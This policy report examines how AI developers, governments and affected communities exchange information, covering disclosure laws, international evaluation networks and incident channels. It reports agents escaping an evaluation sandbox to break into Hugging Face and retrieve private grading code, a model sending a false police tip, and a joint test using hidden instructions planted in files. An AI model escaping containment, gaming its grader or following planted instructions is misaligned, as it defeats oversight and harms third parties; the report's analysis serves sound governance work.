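Much of the contact between American and Chinese specialists happens in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track 2 (official talks are Track 1). The best known on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed statements on red lines for AI alongside Western scientists. He is also one of the senior figures behind CnAISDA. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which connects the Chinese and Western safety communities, jointly wrote a framework for managing frontier risks.

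These experts can do some of the preparation thinly staffed governments cannot. They can agree on terms, compare tests on models anyone can download, and find out which subjects are too sensitive before an official has to raise them. They also keep working when governments change. The scientists who signed the joint statements still knew one another after the Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration.

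China may be better placed to use this work. Several of its leading safety researchers advise the government or run state institutes, and the Foreign Ministry depends on outside experts. But their advice may not have influence beyond the ministry, because it has little power over the rest of the state. The US government has the relevant skills at CAISI, but Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same international meetings.

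Unofficial dialogues cannot solve the problem of access to AI systems. Chinese researchers argue that they need to examine a system to assess its safety, while officials in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for sensitive American technology. Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos with a Chinese think tank shows that an invitation to cooperate does little to secure access when a developer controls the model. Scientists also cannot commit their governments to anything. A shared list of red lines becomes policy only if an official such as Bessent or He takes it up, and neither has specialists of his own to explain why a particular line matters.

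## What do AI developers have to tell governments?

What a developer has to tell governments depends largely on where it offers its models. The European Union, China and California have binding rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Most leading developers are American, but the US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with them. The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026.

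| Channel | What developers disclose | To whom and when | Protection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (in force) | Large training runs, safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | EU AI Office: within two weeks for training runs, by release for model reports, within 2 to 15 days for incidents | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
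| California's SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical safety incidents | The public, by release; a state emergency office, every three months for internal use and within 15 days for incidents | Redaction of trade secrets; reports exempt from public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, safety incidents | The public; a state office, within 72 hours for incidents | Redaction of sensitive details | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
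| US executive order of June 2026 (in use) | Access to the most capable closed models | Several agencies, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Confidentiality terms, access logs | None |
| Testing agreements with AI institutes (in use) | Access to models for testing | CAISI or the UK institute, often before release | Terms of each agreement | None |
| China's filing system (in force) | Security self-assessment, training data sources, test questions, blocked keywords | Cyberspace Administration, before public launch | Officials' duty to protect trade secrets | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

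### Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty can therefore apply while the model is still in training, and is one of the few that cover unreleased systems. The developer must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office.

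The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, adds detail to the AI Act's requirements. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework, which explains how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement.

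California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report an incident.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock (2026), distinguishes transparency requirements, which make a company publish information, from reporting requirements, which make it give information to a government agency. The state laws mainly impose transparency requirements, and they demand much less detail than the EU's Code. Winter and Bullock consider this sensible because state governments generally cannot store or use sensitive reports well. SB 53 does include some reporting requirements,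 however. Developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The summaries are useful only if someone in that office can tell whether the model behavior they describe is alarming.

### What Washington gets without a law

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a federal rule requiring companies building the most advanced AI systems to report regularly on the results of their safety tests and on how they protected model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. According to Winter and Bullock, the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

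The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later still. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

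Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is classified. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. A small developer could therefore be building a model without knowing whether the government would want to review it.

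CAISI is an older channel between AI developers and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to give it access to their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that later that month the White House was still pressing Meta to sign. CAISI's agreements can cover more dangers than the executive order, whose tests concern only cyberattacks.

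The executive order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model, but the government has still influenced releases. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI did not describe its decision that way. But OpenAI clearly changed its launch because officials asked it to, so refusing such a request may have consequences even without a legal penalty.

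Congress could give these arrangements a legal basis. Three major proposals from its members, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### China's filing system

Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China to get clearance for a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The developer assesses the service's security itself and submits the results, along with the keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing. Officials can also demand an explanation of where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

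China's required tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. The rules do not apply to models that a developer uses only internally or for research. Chinese regulators may therefore know in detail how a chatbot answers questions about the Communist Party but know little about whether an unreleased model can break into a power grid.

### Do developers keep their promises?

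*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including one to share information about dangers with governments and each other. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

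The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

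All the companies met the first indicator simply by belonging to a consortium that the US AI institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last, because they had testing agreements with the institute. Google and Microsoft would also qualify today by the same standard, bringing the total to 4 of 16. Even the last indicator measures only whether a company has agreed to give access, not what the institute has learned from it.

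The scores may also be too low, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof and some may have shared information with officials privately. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, so when a company publishes no proof, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assesses what the companies promise, not what they do. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice of every company would have scored 54%. The median score was 20% on governance, the part of the rating that includes transparency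 to outsiders.

Low scores are unsurprising in such a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice of criteria is partly a matter of judgement. Their findings on wording matter more for governments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and several companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. SB 53 allows fines when a developer breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little and to keep their commitments too vague to break easily.

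The newest commitments from AI developers have deadlines. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The headline of Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord's legal status. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review.

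Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, which is more than the 2023 commitments allowed. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires a company to give the auditor's findings to the government.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents from July 2026 show how the authorities learned about AI misbehaviour. In the first, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

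- **July:** OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when the agents broke in. It had meant to keep them isolated.
- **19 July:** Five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November.
- **August:** METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack.
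- **24 August:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all announced containment failures by this date, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. It held a public discussion of them with a Washington think tank, and a member of Congress gave the opening speech.
- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

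It is unclear when OpenAI first told any government about the attack. The detailed figures came from METR, a private organisation, so officials who wanted to know its scale had to rely on METR's access to OpenAI's records.

The second incident did far less damage, but took longer to come to light.

- **July:** Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam.
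- **About two months later:** Anthropic had detected the tip and reported it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).
- **9 October:** Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described the tip as one of several unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

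For those two months, the police did not know that an AI system had written the tip they had received, and Anthropic, which could have traced it, had not noticed. The recipient of a message from a model can seldom identify the sender, so an authority usually has to wait for the developer to tell it.

SB 53, one of the new laws, was in force, but it might not have brought either case to light sooner because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control or a theft of weights that kills or injures somebody, and harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in might fit the last description, but the false tip fits none of them.

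The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the EU rules apply to models on the European market, and developers also evaluate models they have not released. In July the Commission could not yet impose fines, and New York's law had not taken effect.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. If Anthropic took most of the two months to notice the tip, even a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference. A developer that watches its models closely will have more to report than one that does not, and may look worse as a result.

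### What governments seldom learn

It would help governments most to know what unreleased systems can do, how developers use AI internally, and what has nearly gone wrong. Most disclosure rules instead cover models on sale and harm that has already happened.

A government that sees only the models on sale is always somewhat behind what developers have internally. The EU's two-week notice reveals that a large model exists, but not what it can do. Under the US framework, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to public release, according to Axios. Such models are more useful for testing because they behave much like the final product, but the government learns about a new capability only weeks before others can use it. Thirty days may be long enough to test a model, but the same executive order gave officials 60 days just to design the framework.

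Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal evaluation. California is the exception, since its quarterly summaries are specifically about internal use. These summaries are written by the developers themselves and cover only catastrophic risks.

Near misses are the most neglected of the three. None of the laws in the table imposes a general duty to report them, although SB 53's clause on deceptive models comes close. For example, a false tip that detectives ignore is a near miss, because it could have sent them to an innocent person's door if they had believed it. If developers reported near misses, officials could see whether they were becoming more common before somebody got hurt.

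### Objections to wider duties

Winter and Bullock make a general case for governments to collect more information now and postpone most restrictions on AI developers. They believe that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. They also consider some government oversight inevitable, and it takes years to build an agency that can do it well. An agency that began collecting reports only in an emergency would handle them badly, and a poorly informed government would probably regulate too harshly.

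Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of a rule written too early. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that an agency should define which models count, because it can change a definition faster than a legislature can. SB 53 still relies on a fixed computing-power threshold. The federal framework leaves the decision to the NSA's director, which is more flexible, but companies cannot easily challenge a threshold they are not allowed to see.

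Developers argue that disclosure could help their competitors by revealing trade secrets. This is a serious objection to publishing technical details, but a weaker one to sharing them with an agency in confidence. When the Commerce Department consulted on its reporting rule, none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea, according to Winter and Bullock. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. However, confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking the information and makes it harder for one government to share what it learns with others. As of October, it was unclear whether the US framework even allowed such sharing, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

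**Security.** A government that collects secrets about frontier AI becomes a target for spies. The UK institute's containment failure shows that public bodies can also lose control of AI agents. Winter and Bullock reply that agencies should start with modest reports and learn to protect them before they need anything more sensitive. That works for written reports, which reveal much less than a model itself. Pre-release access to models is riskier, and the safeguards in the US framework, such as access logs and limits on staff, address that risk more directly.

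**Cost.** Winter and Bullock estimate that the Commerce Department's rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but developers already test their models, and the revenue threshold in SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties. Governments face the larger expense, because they need specialists to read the reports. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, and argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worthwhile. This follows only if transformative AI is a real possibility soon, which they assume and do not defend. Readers who doubt it could still support a reporting rule that affects only five companies, since it would cost little whether or not transformative AI arrives soon.

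**Reliance on the developer's own account.** A developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results, so more reports may only give governments more of the developer's account. Winter and Bullock propose independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees who work on catastrophic risks. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that involves no breach of the law. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report such dangers in the United States.

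Audits also have limits. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. Testing by an AI institute avoids this problem, but only for models the institute can access. Governments probably need all of these sources, because each can expose gaps in the others.

Winter and Bullock assume that reporting places almost no burden on innovation. That became less certain in 2026, when the government restricted Mythos about two months after Anthropic disclosed what the model could do. If developers conclude that candour leads to restrictions, they have a reason to look less hard for dangers or to describe them vaguely.

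A legal duty would reduce this problem, because a developer would no longer stand out by being open. The Center for American Progress also wants the government to disclose any restriction on a model and courts to be able to review it. American aviation has a tested approach to near misses. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public record but does not offer developers a similar waiver.

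## How do governments share what they know about AI with each other?

Governments are fairly open about comparing their methods for testing AI. There is much less public evidence that they share findings about unreleased models or serious incidents. A government that shares such findings may upset the developer that supplied them or help a rival.

### A network for comparing methods

The main forum is a network of AI institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share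 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI represents US interests there (NIST, 2026).

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight practices on which the members agreed. Evaluators should decide what question a test is meant to answer before they run it, and whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. They should check their results for errors, state how uncertain they are, and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. They should also report each test separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

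The advice on uncertainty matters even for simple scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may be no better, but a minister who saw only the two scores would probably think it was better.

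The network's first guidance document followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers computer-marked tests that use existing questions. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a malicious user, and the interpretation of results. Those are the areas where governments most need to agree about frontier AI. Members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

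### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one.

| Exercise | Models | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus a cybersecurity part | The automated marker disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones |
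| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages, plus a cybersecurity part | The models acted safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks |

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email someone when two contacts had the same name. An agent passed if it refused the harmful task, ignored the hidden instruction or asked which contact the user meant.

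Two other AI models and human reviewers judged the results. One model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When a task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the models classified it as harmless. An institute that relied only on automated judges could therefore be badly wrong about how safe an agent is.

The pass rates are less informative, because the testers ran each combination of model and language only once and some agents identified the test as a simulation. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so the pass rates partly measure competence. Seah and colleagues say the aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rate these two.

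Members also work in pairs. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak data when doing customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

### Why joint tests need members who can run them

Members contribute very different things to joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, and Australia ran them in both exercises where it had a recorded role. The United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran models in one. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running any.

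In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and wrote the scoring instructions. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could spot a wrong verdict in Kiswahili but, as far as the reports show, could not change the judge and run the test again.

If only one member runs a test, a mistake in the setup affects everyone's results, and the other members can agree on how to read the outputs without being able to confirm that they are right. French staff noticed that the instructions for one test asked the judge to work out what kind of task it was looking at, which the testers already knew. They rewrote the instructions and ran the whole test on a model they hosted themselves. South Korea tried the tasks on models of different sizes and found that larger ones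 were generally safer, with one unexplained exception.

Not every member has to run every test, and dividing the work saves money. Canada is rich, so it may have concentrated on translation and analysis by choice. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. But a joint result is much stronger if at least two members can produce it independently, which requires staff, computing power and access to the model.

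### What members keep back

When the network began, its members promised to share research and test results "as appropriate". They have not settled what that means, and their February 2026 post lists what to share as an open question. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed an answer for the two institutes that had the best access to developers:

- **Share by default:** testing and risk-management standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, and lessons about running an institute.
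- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and results for models already on the market.
- **Keep from the network for now:** access to unreleased models, results before release, developers' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers.

The last group includes most of what a foreign government would need to prepare for a dangerous model before its release. Thurnherr would hold it back mainly because the institutes depend on developers' goodwill, and a developer whose results leaked to a competitor might stop cooperating. Thurnherr suggests that institutes could still share some of this information with individual trusted allies, and that the balance between sharing and withholding would change if institutes gained the power to demand information.

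The Canadian post proposes somewhat more sharing. Evaluators could use secure channels to send members of the network methods for getting past a model's safeguards, but would not make those methods public. Members may already exchange more in private than either proposal suggests.

### Unequal access to Mythos and Fable

Most governments could not examine the most powerful models of 2026. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in April, but Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

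In June, Anthropic released two more models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government and the UK institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

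Other governments had little basis for judging whether the order was justified. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had heard only verbally about a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But if its account is right, the US government had not given its full reasons even to the company that built the models.

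Constantin reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos Preview under the order, while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

The restrictions ended on 30 June, when the department wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the US government.

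The episode lasted only 18 days, but it showed that a foreign government can lose access to an American model within hours, whatever it has agreed with the developer. The UK was better placed than most because it had tested Fable before the launch, so it could still use those findings when the model was no longer available.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government faces a disclosure dilemma when information that would help others cooperate would also help them compete or attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed one form of it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). For a limit on weapons to work, a state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. If convincing the rival requires revealing more than is safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even when both would gain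 from one.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could go anywhere might have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but they would also have learned how the regime protected itself. Better technology can ease the problem. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's launchers by satellite, without sending inspectors onto its bases.

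AI is hard to check from a distance because a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let outsiders inspect military data centres or classified research. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the power is off. That would reveal very little to the rivals, but the owner could not use the chips.

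The same trade-off applies to less ambitious exchanges. The last column of this table suggests ways to reveal less.

| Information | Use to another government | What it could give away | Less revealing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Preparing for a new capability | How far ahead a developer is, and which research is worth copying | Whether a model has passed an agreed threshold |
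| Data-centre locations | Checking a rival's computing power | Targets for spying or sabotage | Total computing power in each region |
| Incident details | Finding the same problem at home | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | Type of incident, warning signs and remedy |

The less revealing versions are also harder to check. For example, a rival given only a regional total, rather than an address it can visit, has to take the figure on trust.

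Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson offer a partial solution in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Governments and companies often have evidence that somebody is breaking international rules, but withhold it to protect a spy or a trade secret. Carnegie and Carson found that international bodies receive more of this evidence when they can keep it confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, made more use of its members' intelligence after it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In February 1993 its board saw American satellite images of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed meeting, and then backed a demand to inspect the site.

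An AI body of this kind could receive full test results from one government and tell the others only whether it agreed with the conclusion. The other governments would have to trust the body, and those with the most information could choose what it saw. It would therefore need its own experts. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger and found that they were forgeries. An AI body without its own evaluators could not similarly check whether a test report was misleading.

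Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect these secrets particularly badly. For example, test questions that a government sends to a foreign developer could end up in the next model's training data.

### Ways to share less and still be useful

The simplest design gives each audience a different amount of detail. Suppose an institute finds that a model is dangerously good at cyberattacks. Under the Canadian proposal, the public might learn what the institute tested and how sure it was of the result. Trusted governments could also see how the testers got past the safeguards, and the developer would receive every weakness they found. Governments would have to decide in advance who counts as trusted. Governments outside the network might receive only the public version,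 although they could face the same attacks.

In a second design, the office that receives incident reports would remove the names of the developer and customer and the exact method, combine each report with similar ones and circulate the pattern. This works in aviation, where there are many pilots, but there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. The office could wait until several developers had reported the same problem, but then the warning would come late. Anonymous reports are therefore better for spotting trends than for emergencies.

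Cybersecurity offers a model for faster sharing. Banks and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. Each warning can carry a colour that shows how widely it may be shared, from red for named recipients only to green for the wider security community. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked this kind of sharing second in importance for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to developers and governments, but this proposal would benefit many others too.

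An international centre would also need a common definition of an incident. Qiao and colleagues define an incident as an event with consequences such as injury or property loss. Under that definition, members would not have to report near misses.

A hotline is for events that cannot wait, so each government needs somebody on duty who is allowed to speak, and a rule about when to call. The International Health Regulations have such a rule. A state must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak if it judges that the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The United States and China could adopt a similar test for their new incident channel. But no rule can make the other side answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after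 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Finally, governments could notify each other of new capabilities. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gave the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would land, but nothing about its design. For AI, two governments could work as follows:

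1. They agree on a few thresholds, such as a level of help with making biological weapons.
2. Each tests its own developers' systems, including unreleased ones.
3. On fixed dates, both report which thresholds their developers have passed, so neither has to go first.

Missile launches are visible from space, so a false notice about one would soon be detected, but an AI capability inside a laboratory is easier to hide. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take more risks, so notices are safest for dangers that give neither side an advantage, such as AI helping terrorists make weapons.

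### How a warning could get lost

Suppose that a developer in country A finds that a customer's AI agent has broken into the software that controls the pumps at a waterworks in country B. Nobody loses their water supply. Country C uses the same software. A and B belong to the international network, but C does not. The warning has to pass through six steps:

1. **The developer notices.** Its monitoring picks up the agent's commands, and its staff realise that the pumps are real. If they assume that the customer is running an exercise, the warning stops here.
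2. **The developer tells A's government.** It may have no duty to do so, because the attack harmed nobody.
3. **A's specialists judge how serious it is.** They may not have access to the model, or an intelligence agency may want to keep the weakness secret and use it.
4. **A's government decides to tell others.** Its agreement with the developer may not allow this, or it may fear the consequences. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries imposed travel bans within days.
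5. **The message reaches B and C.** A's institute knows its counterpart in B from joint tests, although their published work concerns methods, not emergencies. It may have no contact in C.
6. **B and C warn their waterworks.** The officials who receive the message have to understand it and find out who uses the software.

If each of the six steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the warning would get through about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

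The developer could save time by contacting the waterworks or B's computer emergency team directly. Either could repair the software without knowing much about AI. But B's government would not learn what the model can do or whether it could break into other systems.

If the waterworks noticed the attack first, the information would have to go the other way. B would see strange commands but not know that they came from an AI agent. To find out, it would need help from a developer it probably has no legal power over, or from a government that may not want to reveal what the model can do.

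## How are the people most affected by disruption informed and heard?

Employers and developers usually know how AI will affect people before they do. The people affected can respond in several ways, but few of these responses require a company or government to change a decision. The groups with the most at stake are workers whose tasks AI can do, communities near data centres, victims of AI incidents, and countries without a major developer.

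### What each group needs to know

Workers need to know which of their tasks an employer plans to automate while they still have wages and time to retrain or look for another job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found displaced workers now need about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

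Before a council approves a data centre, nearby residents need to know how much electricity and water it will use, who will pay for new power lines, and how many jobs will remain once it is built. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that this work ends when the building is finished. Other facts can take years to come out. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret. It gave up about a year later, and residents learned that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

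Victims of an incident first need to know that an AI system was involved and who runs it. The Philadelphia police knew neither when they received a false tip. Countries without an AI developer need to know which jobs AI could soon do before they set budgets and design training programmes.

### What the jobs data measure

Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs in the United States that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As Lichtenberg explains, the count includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who quit. It may also include layoffs with other causes, because blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting that sales are weak. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

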